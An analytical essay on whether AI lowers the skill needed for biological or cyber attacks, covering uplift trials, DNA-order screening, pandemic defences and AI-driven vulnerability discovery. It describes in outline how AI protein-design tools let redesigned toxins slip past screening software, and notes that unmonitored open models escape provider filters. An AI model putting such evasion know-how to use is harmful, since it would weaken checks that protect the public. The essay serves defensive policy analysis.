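The shortage of skill among people who want to commit mass murder may not be an accident. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), argues that causing destruction on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person will rarely want to kill huge numbers of strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, but can't. Amodei's fear is that AI will raise the loner to the level of the virologist, by walking him through the work over weeks or months in the way that technical support helps someone with a broken computer. (Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI models, so he is an interested party, though the argument can be judged without relying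 on his word.)

In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability used to mean much the same thing until computers separated them. Hacking in the 1990s took real knowledge, until experts wrote tools that "script kiddies" could run with very little understanding. Schneier argues that AI does the same for many other fields. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, but murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier thinks this is because the long process of learning these skills also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine skip the training that would have taught them that code.

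Amodei mostly describes how long training selects people who were unlikely to be killers in the first place, while Schneier describes how training changes people. The difference affects how much protection would remain once people had a good AI adviser. If training filters people out because it demands patience and discipline, any attack that still takes months of careful work will keep doing so, even with an AI system explaining each step. But if the protection comes from teachers and colleagues, it disappears as soon as someone can learn alone.

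Trained people have carried out attacks. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have sent the anthrax letters that American politicians and journalists received in 2001. Bleek knows of only two non-state attempts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and those letters, and people with scientific training appear to have been central to both. There is also evidence that terrorists in general are fairly well educated.

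Amodei replies that even if he is right, we should expect the people who succeed at attacks demanding great ability to be highly capable, however rare the motive is among experts. Suppose one expert in a million wants to commit such an attack, compared with one in 100,000 other people. Experts would be ten times less likely to want to attack, but they would still carry out every successful attack. He cites school shootings, which require little ability, as a sign of what less capable people do when lack of skill doesn't stop them.

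The reply is reasonable, but it also means that a list of successful attackers can't confirm his premise. Confirming it would require comparing how often trained and untrained people attempt attacks, which is hard because untrained people who give up early usually leave no record.

Aum is a harder case for Schneier's argument. Endo had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor, but their training did not stop them from taking part in the group's crimes. Bleek describes how the inner circle, about a dozen people, moved in stages from secretly disposing of a body to killing a member who wanted to leave, and then to attacking the public. Each crime made the next one easier and made it harder to leave. Loyalty to a group can apparently overcome whatever ethics a profession teaches.

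The sect also shows that someone who wants to cause harm can rely on other people for the skills. Asahara recruited members who had some of them. Recruiting is slow and risky, because any new member might reveal the plan, and Asahara could only use the experts who happened to join. Someone with an AI system in Endo's role would need no recruits, and that may matter as much as the quality of the advice.

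Amodei's view seems to contradict Righetti's assumption that newcomers are much less likely than experts to attempt an attack. Both could be right, since someone may want to kill people without being willing to spend months on a laboratory project. The disagreement matters because Righetti's estimate of a 1% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic depends on that assumption. If each newcomer added as much risk as an existing expert, the chance would be about 1.7%, and if each added twice as much, it would be more than 3%.

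Amodei says he rarely hears the best objection to his view, which is that bad actors may not use the ability even when they have it. A pathogen may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent men have. He adds that methods of murder go in and out of fashion for reasons unrelated to technology. The United States had many serial killers in the 1970s and 1980s, and more mass shootings later. He still considers this "very flimsy protection", because fashions can change, ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 are patient, and the motive has to appear only once. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

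### From the screen to the bench

Experiments can test whether AI systems supply the missing skill. The results depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

AI models do very well on biology tests that can be taken on a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of the experts on the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which covers problems that arise in practical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people who knew little biology on eight sets of questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts who had used the internet were available for four of the sets, and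 the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

The laboratory results are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site, which ran the trial, gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, in simplified form and with harmless material. The organisers taught them safety but no technique, and did not tell them which materials to use. One group, chosen at random, could consult the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, while the other had only the internet. Staff judged the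 results without knowing which group each sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Participants who completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Participants who succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, though the gap in success rates was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. AI users also got further through the tasks before they stopped. At 21 of the 22 stages Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group had completed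 the stage. Pooling all the data, they estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time. The result is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that it made no difference to the few who came close.

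Several things could explain why AI gave a fourfold advantage in on-screen tests but a doubtful one in the lab. Specialists write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake an expert might have caught. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right materials.

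Some of the knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold the equipment. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Novices may also be bad at getting help from a model that is able to provide it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness on the computer tasks, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. If the obstacle is poor questions, practice, better interfaces or models that offer guidance unprompted could remove it, even if models got no better at biology. However, the participants who used AI most were no better at growing cells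 than those who used it least.

Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it with no AI and no teacher. This is evidence against the idea that hands-on skill is a great barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis arguing that studies of uplift understate the risk because they exaggerate how much practical know-how people need. But the other core tasks in the trial were harder than expected, which gives some support to the view that hands-on skill is a barrier.

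Developers' own estimates tend to be higher. Amodei writes that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, but he doesn't describe the measurements. A doubling is within the range that Hong and colleagues found for a typical task and a tripling is above it, though the two estimates may not concern the same kind of work. Because of its result, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, including a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons. In January 2026 Amodei thought that, without safeguards, models were probably close to being able to help someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

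Findings like these go out of date quickly. In 2023 sceptics said AI gave people no information they couldn't find with Google. In late 2024 a US national commission on biotechnology still concluded that AI models added no meaningful risk beyond existing sources of information, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Within a year Anthropic was reporting a possible doubling or tripling. The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and two of them appeared only in its final weeks, when the participants had little time left to benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that newer systems could do. Their comparison between kinds of evidence will probably last longer, and it gives a reason to be careful with any claim about laboratory ability that relies on test scores alone.

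### How many people are capable, and what stops the rest

Writers on AI risk in 2023 often repeated that about 30,000 people could create new pathogens. The figure goes back to the biologist Kevin Esvelt and was a rough estimate of how many people had the necessary training and access to technology. Nobody had tested whether they could do it. Righetti's starting figure of 89,000 is three times as large, probably more because it defines "capable" differently than because the number of capable people grew. Both figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

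AI had probably changed these numbers only slightly by the middle of 2025. A 1.4-fold improvement on single tasks is far smaller than the elevenfold rise in capable people that Righetti, also one of Hong's co-authors, expects from future AI that can teach laboratory skills. How much the number has risen since then is much less certain. Newer models can provide more knowledge, and a lack of knowledge was part of what held the novices back, but someone still has to do the work by hand. AI systems can now give advice over live video, which might convey some of what the participants were getting from YouTube, and automated laboratories could eventually take over the manual work.

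Obtaining materials is a separate barrier that the trial did not test. The participants worked in a stocked laboratory and chose from an inventory, whereas Aum, with millions of dollars, seems to have failed to obtain a dangerous agent. Advice alone does not supply materials, although a good adviser might suggest where to look for them. Much also depends on whether companies that sell DNA check their orders.

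Organisation is harder to assess. A person working alone with an AI system avoids the flattery and rivalries that hampered Aum, but has no one to share the work. Active Site's eight-week laboratory study did not require participants to set up the laboratory, buy supplies or combine the separate tasks into one process. Although participants were paid by the hour and got a bonus at the end, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

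Fear of detection stopped Aum several times when lack of skill had not. AI could strengthen or weaken this barrier. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and report the people who make them. Schneier expects this to help for a few months at best, because people can run open models unmonitored on their own machines. Amodei adds that nothing obliges companies to keep paying for their filters, which for some Anthropic models come to almost 5% of the cost of running them. A solitary attacker also has no accomplices who might inform the police, which is one reason Kaczynski evaded capture for so long. The FBI caught him only after his brother recognised his writing.

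## Preventing and containing a deliberate pandemic

The World Health Organization estimated, based on excess deaths, that Covid-19 killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021. In early 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated the lost output at $13.8 trillion through 2024. No one is known to have started a pandemic on purpose, but writers on AI often treat a deliberate one as the clearest case of attack being easier than defence. Defenders would have several chances to stop one, from screening DNA orders to treating the sick.

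### Why the attacker's effort matters so little

An attacker who wants to destroy ten times as many buildings needs about ten times as many bombs. A contagious disease breaks this link between effort and damage, because the people who catch it do most of the spreading. If d is the number of days in which infections double, then:

**Infections after t days = infections at the start × 2^(t ÷ d)**

In parts of Europe in early March 2020, infections doubled roughly every three days, which means they grew tenfold in about ten days. At that rate, an attacker who infects 1,000 people at the start instead of 100 gains only about ten days, and defenders can offset most of that by detecting the outbreak a week sooner. The table assumes 100 initial infections.

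| Doubling time | Infections if the response starts on day 30 | Infections if it starts on day 23 | Reduction from the extra week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3.3 million | 290,000 | 91% |
| 3 days | 102,000 | 20,000 | 80% |
| 5 days | 6,400 | 2,400 | 62% |
| 7 days | 1,950 | 975 | 50% |

The final death toll falls this much only if the response stops the growth. Otherwise, much the same epidemic arrives a week later. In 2025, the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded from modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. That is well short of 80%, probably in part because many people had started staying at home before the lockdown.

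An outbreak grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks when that average, known as R, is below one. If R is 3, defenders have to prevent more than two thirds of transmission to make the outbreak shrink. They can combine partial measures to do this. Three measures that each cut transmission by a third bring R from 3 to 2, then to 1.33, then to 0.89, and the outbreak dies out. The same three measures would fail against a disease as contagious as measles, because R would only fall from about 15 to 4.4.

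SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed 774. Health workers stopped it within months by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, without a vaccine or a specific drug. They had time to do this because people with SARS were most infectious after they had become seriously ill. People with Covid-19 often passed it on before they had any symptoms, which made isolation much less effective. An attacker who could choose the pathogen would presumably prefer one that spreads before symptoms appear.

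### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers who need a gene can order it from a company that makes DNA. Screening software compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review flagged orders and check who the customer is. In the harm equation, screening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while the later stages of defence lower the harm per success. Because screening happens before the company ships anything, it is the only stage that doesn't have to work faster than an outbreak spreads. It is also cheap, since at least one screening system, SecureDNA, is free and companies that use it only have to pay the staff who follow up its warnings.

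Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI programs that design proteins could redesign toxic ones to get past the screening software while keeping their structure and possibly their function, as Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), which summarises the resulting paper in *Science*, reports that screening tools missed thousands of the redesigned variants. The researchers then worked with DNA companies and the software's makers to update it. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, as Donlon reports in the trade press.

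Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the 97% applies only to the variants most likely to work like the natural protein. The designs were also computer predictions, and it is unclear how the proteins would have behaved in reality. Toxins do not spread from person to person, but the study matters for pandemics because companies use the same kind of software to catch orders for parts of dangerous viruses.

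The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites the original failure as evidence that comparing orders with a database of known threats is increasingly insufficient. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports more encouraging results from later tests of four updated tools, which had to recognise redesigned proteins from short fragments. Two did so reliably without further changes, even with fragments shorter than those covered by US guidelines, and upgrades improved the other two. He still thinks the field urgently needs new approaches, since a database cannot contain a threat that nobody has seen before. However, the defenders found the flaw themselves and fixed most of it before publishing.

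The weakest point of screening is that many sellers don't have to do it. The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how one executive order made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2023 and another reversed this in 2025. A replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes its main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who have to screen all but the shortest orders, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must run only jobs that approved screening software has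 authorised. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers who serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, includes reactions from several specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that the agency in charge of testing the software will get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the many benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that ordering synthetic DNA is not the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

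Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even these ambitious targets would leave gaps: if 80% of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those do it accurately, 28% of suppliers would still let a dangerous order through. An attacker who knew which suppliers those were would face no barrier, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that buyers can't identify them. An attacker who has to guess risks being reported to the police with each attempt.

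A law requiring screening could close much of the gap, and bills in both chambers of Congress would do this. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favour of such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American companies that make DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers would adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers, which might spread screening faster than a treaty could.

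### Detecting an outbreak early

Chinese health authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. They confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and closed off the city three days later. In the 20 days between the report and the confirmation, infections would have grown about sevenfold if they doubled weekly and a hundredfold if they doubled every three days. Scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January, so some of the delay came from officials who were slow to share or act on what doctors were telling them, a problem that better instruments would not have fixed.

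Hospitals usually test for familiar infections, so they may miss a new disease if its first patients seem to have flu. Monitoring programmes could detect it by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage samples and looking for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. Very little of that material comes from any one virus, so a cheap programme may notice an outbreak only after a substantial share of a city has been infected. Sequencing more material, more often and in more places, allows earlier detection but costs more. In 2025 the US administration proposed cutting the country's wastewater monitoring programme, which mostly tests for known diseases, from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

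An alarm is also useless without a plan for responding to it. Few governments would close an airport because of an unusual genetic sequence in sewage, and officials would soon ignore a system that raised false alarms every month.

### Respirators and clean air

A vaccine works against one pathogen or a few related ones, but a filter removes particles from the air whatever they contain. People can therefore use the same filter before anyone has identified the pathogen, and keep using it if an attacker switches to another. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, catches at least 95% of the particles in a standard test. Reusable rubber respirators filter as well or better, last for years and cost about $30 each. A government could give one to each of 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion, and those workers could keep food supplies, power and hospitals running through a much worse disease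 than Covid-19.

Respirators have to be stockpiled before the outbreak starts. In March 2020, US officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic, and factories took months to meet demand. People also have to wear them. In a large randomised trial in Bangladesh, a campaign raised the share of villagers wearing masks from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, which leak, so it provides little evidence of what good respirators could do if everyone at risk wore one properly.

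Cleaning indoor air requires less of people. In a room with well-mixed air, replacing or filtering the air five times an hour instead of once cuts the concentration of airborne virus by up to 80%. Equipment that runs all the time is the only measure here that protects people before anyone detects an outbreak. It gives less protection to two people talking at close range, and none against diseases that spread by touch or through water. The main obstacle is the number of buildings. A portable filter costs a few hundred dollars, but a country has millions of classrooms, offices and waiting rooms, and their owners have to pay for equipment that mostly benefits other people.

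### Vaccines and treatment

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within three days of the genome's publication. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 2 December, Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Trials and manufacturing therefore took almost all of the eleven months, by the end of which countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London estimate that vaccines then prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year, and that having them within 100 days of the virus's identification would have prevented about 8 million more. The US government alone spent at least $31.9 billion on developing, making and buying the messenger RNA vaccines, a small sum beside the IMF's $13.8 trillion.

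Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come far too late to contain a fast outbreak. If infections double every three days, they double 33 times in that period, which would turn one infection into ten billion, more than the number of people alive. Real epidemics slow down before that because people become immune or stay at home, but a vaccine can only save people if other measures keep them uninfected until it arrives. A vaccine may also never arrive, as with HIV, which still has none after four decades of research.

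Treatments followed a similar pattern. By June 2020 a British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors could use it at once because it already existed. Paxlovid, an antiviral pill for Covid-19, became available only at the end of 2021. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists broad-spectrum antivirals among the ways to reduce biological risk. These drugs would work against many viruses, so they could be ready before a pandemic, as dexamethasone was.

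### The claim that offence leads

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a significant advantage in biology because cures take longer to develop than new threats, pathogens multiply before countermeasures are ready, and many viruses still have no cure. It concludes that AI systems able to engineer biological weapons should not be freely available. These are good reasons to expect vaccines to be late, but they have little bearing on filters and respirators, which don't have to be invented after the pathogen appears.

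The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It makes five comparisons between attackers and defenders, and four favour attackers, according to the summary in Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025).

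Speed is one of the four, since pathogens multiply faster than people can test and distribute vaccines. Exponential growth and the week or two the body needs to respond to a vaccine are facts of biology, but people decide how long trials last and how many factories are kept ready.

An attacker also needs only one of the more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans, while defenders must prepare for all of them. This is a serious problem for vaccine stockpiles but a much smaller one for air filters, because the same filter works against most airborne pathogens.

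The study also finds that attackers can fail repeatedly while defenders must succeed every time. This seems too strong. Aum Shinrikyo failed repeatedly without being stopped, but a failed attempt can lead to an arrest, and a successful release does not always cause a pandemic. Defenders who miss an attacker's order for DNA may still contain the outbreak, as health authorities contained SARS. The claim is most convincing for a pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear and is far more contagious than Covid-19, because every later stage of defense would then have to work almost perfectly.

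The fourth comparison is cost. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions every year. Defenders should care more about how their spending compares with their losses than about this ratio. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate preparation would cost the world about $31 billion a year. If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 happened once a century, the average loss would be $138 billion a year, so the spending would pay for itself by preventing just under a quarter of the losses, even without counting the lives saved. It would pay off even if nobody ever attacked, because natural pandemics do the same damage and clean air reduces ordinary flu.

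Defenders have the advantage only in access to tools and knowledge. They have more money and laboratories and can work openly, while attackers have to hide. Turner thinks this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI more capable.

AI could help attackers design pathogens as well as advise people who lack laboratory skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a biological AI model that designed a substantially altered virus, though one that infects only bacteria. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a researcher named Guerra proposes letting only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. This would slow some useful research, since biologists have traditionally shared their data freely.

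Defenders can use AI too, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to this as to the threat. How much AI helps depends on which stage of the response it speeds up. Faster vaccine design would have saved only a few days in 2020, though it could matter a great deal for diseases like HIV, where researchers have struggled to find a working design. Using AI to detect a new pathogen in sewage or hospital records a week sooner could help far more, based on the arithmetic in the table. There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works in practice.

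AI may still favour attackers for a while, because they can use a design as soon as they can build it. Defenders also have to test their designs, get them approved and manufacture them at scale, and AI does not speed up these steps unless governments change how they work.

Attackers probably have the advantage at the moment, because people have few respirators, indoor air is stale and vaccines take most of a year to become available. But much of that advantage exists because governments have chosen not to buy better defences, and not all of their choices are improving. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects to develop messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although that technology had produced a vaccine design in three days. Gronvall responded to the new screening rules by saying that screening is necessary but only one of many tools, and that vaccines and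 hospitals need more of the money.

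## Finding software flaws before attackers do

Defenders of software usually have to find each flaw before they can remove it, whereas an air filter works even against a pathogen that nobody has identified. Attackers look for the same flaws, and one they find first is called a *zero-day* because the developer has had zero days to fix it. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four zero-days in Windows.

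AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a mathematical model of this contest in 2019, when automated tools still missed flaws that people could find. In their model, faster searching helps attackers at first and defenders later.

### A model of the search

A *contest success function* takes the amounts that an attacker and a defender invest and gives the success the attacker can expect. Here success, S, is the number of zero-days the attacker acquires in a given period. N is the total number of flaws in the software, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's search efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. Then:

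**E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N**

E[S] is the expected number of zero-days. The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which equals A until no flaws are left to find. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws, and the attacker finds four and the defender three, we expect seven tenths of the attacker's four, or 2.8, to be zero-days.

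The table shows what happens with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column is calculated as if each side found exactly the expected number of flaws, at random.

| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
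| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Suppose a new AI tool makes everyone five times as good at finding flaws. If both sides start with an effort of 1, the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 0.9 to 2.5. If they start at 2, the same tool cuts them from 1.6 to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. Expected zero-days peak when the defender has found half the flaws, even if one side searches harder than the other, unless the attacker's effort is more than double the defender's.

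A defender with more resources still does better at every stage. If the defender searches twice as hard as the attacker, the expected number of zero-days never exceeds 1.25. But if AI brings in new attackers without new defenders, only A rises, and the number of zero-days rises in proportion to it until the attackers have found every flaw.

Between efforts of 5 and 8, the expected number of zero-days (second-to-last column) falls by more than a third, but the chance that the attacker has at least one (last column) hardly changes. So an attacker who needs only one flaw loses very little until the defender has almost finished. Many attacks, including Stuxnet, need several flaws in combination, and a fall in the number hinders those attacks sooner.

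### Why the advantage changes sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise the model by treating the attack surface as a set of separate points, which each side can cover to a greater or lesser degree. Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- *Gap exploitation*: at some low level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does. Two people who each find one flaw in ten will usually find different ones.
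- *Defensive saturation*: at some higher level, the defender covers every point fully. This is possible in the model because the number of flaws is finite.
- *Local defence superiority*: an attack on a fully covered point fails. A flaw that both sides know about is not a zero-day, and the developer can fix it.
- *Aggregative success*: the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

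They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defending army that grows large enough can guard the whole border. Missile attacks on a warship probably don't follow it. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through if the attacker fires ten, and twenty get through if it fires a hundred. The ship could avoid this only by filling the air around it with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Adding missiles on both sides therefore favours the attacker at every scale.

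Software could be more like the warship than the border, depending on whether defenders can come close to saturation and whether finding a flaw actually eliminates it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that in the first month the organisations found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Most of the 271 were presumably in version 148 too, which would mean the earlier search missed the great majority of the flaws there, even though it had seemed productive.

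Anthropic also searched widely used open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers. It posts running totals on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the figures for 22 May into a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
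|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed flaws faster as the year went on, but between those dates Anthropic sent them more than six new reports for every flaw they fixed. In May Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had just begun. That no longer explains the backlog, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May, more than 900 of those reports would still have been open in November, minus any that Anthropic later removed as duplicates.

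Anthropic also reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. This presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers have fixed, since most of those reported were still waiting for a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Human checking also limits how quickly Anthropic can report flaws, and the company says it has confirmed many that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

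In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by then. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to fix their code themselves, whereas open-source fixes have to go through volunteers. The gap between finding and fixing flaws is therefore partly due to a shortage of paid staff, which more money could reduce.

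These totals come from a company with an interest in its model looking powerful. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check them, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own detailed ledger in September. The dashboard counted 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.)

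Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. There are therefore fewer useful discoveries than the headline figures suggest. This also makes the backlog somewhat less alarming, since maintainers may be leaving the least dangerous flaws until last.

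The backlog matters a great deal for the model, which counts every flaw the defender finds as harmless. Suppose instead that developers fix only a certain share of them. An unfixed flaw is not strictly a zero-day, because the defender knows about it, but it is just as useful to an attacker. With ten flaws and equal effort, the expected number of usable flaws in the attacker's hands is:

| Share of found flaws that developers fix | Effort 1 | Effort 2 | Effort 5 | Effort 8 | Effort 10 |
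|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 12% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

If developers fix half or less of the flaws they find, better search tools help attackers more than defenders, however good the tools become. The 12% figure describes a growing queue at one moment, so it doesn't predict how many flaws developers will eventually fix. But the calculation suggests that much open-source software would now benefit more from additional people to write and check fixes than from a better model for finding flaws.

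Large software companies are probably in a stronger position. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and Microsoft expects its batches of fixes to keep growing for some time. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a spike in the number of flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, including Google, Apple and Mozilla. It thinks part of the rise is because flaws have become easier to find, but allows for other causes.

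In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is mildly reassuring, though spies who use a zero-day carefully may go unnoticed for years. Fixes also protect only those who install them, and many organisations do so late.

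### New flaws

The model leaves out the flaws that programmers add during the search. Suppose they add 100 a year, and each year defenders remove a fixed share of all the flaws present. The number left at the end of each year settles at 400 if defenders remove a fifth of them, 100 if they remove half, and 11 if they remove nine tenths. Defenders never reach zero, but they can keep the number low if they work faster than programmers make mistakes. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly think that, in the long run, automation would decisively favour defence if it let defenders find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

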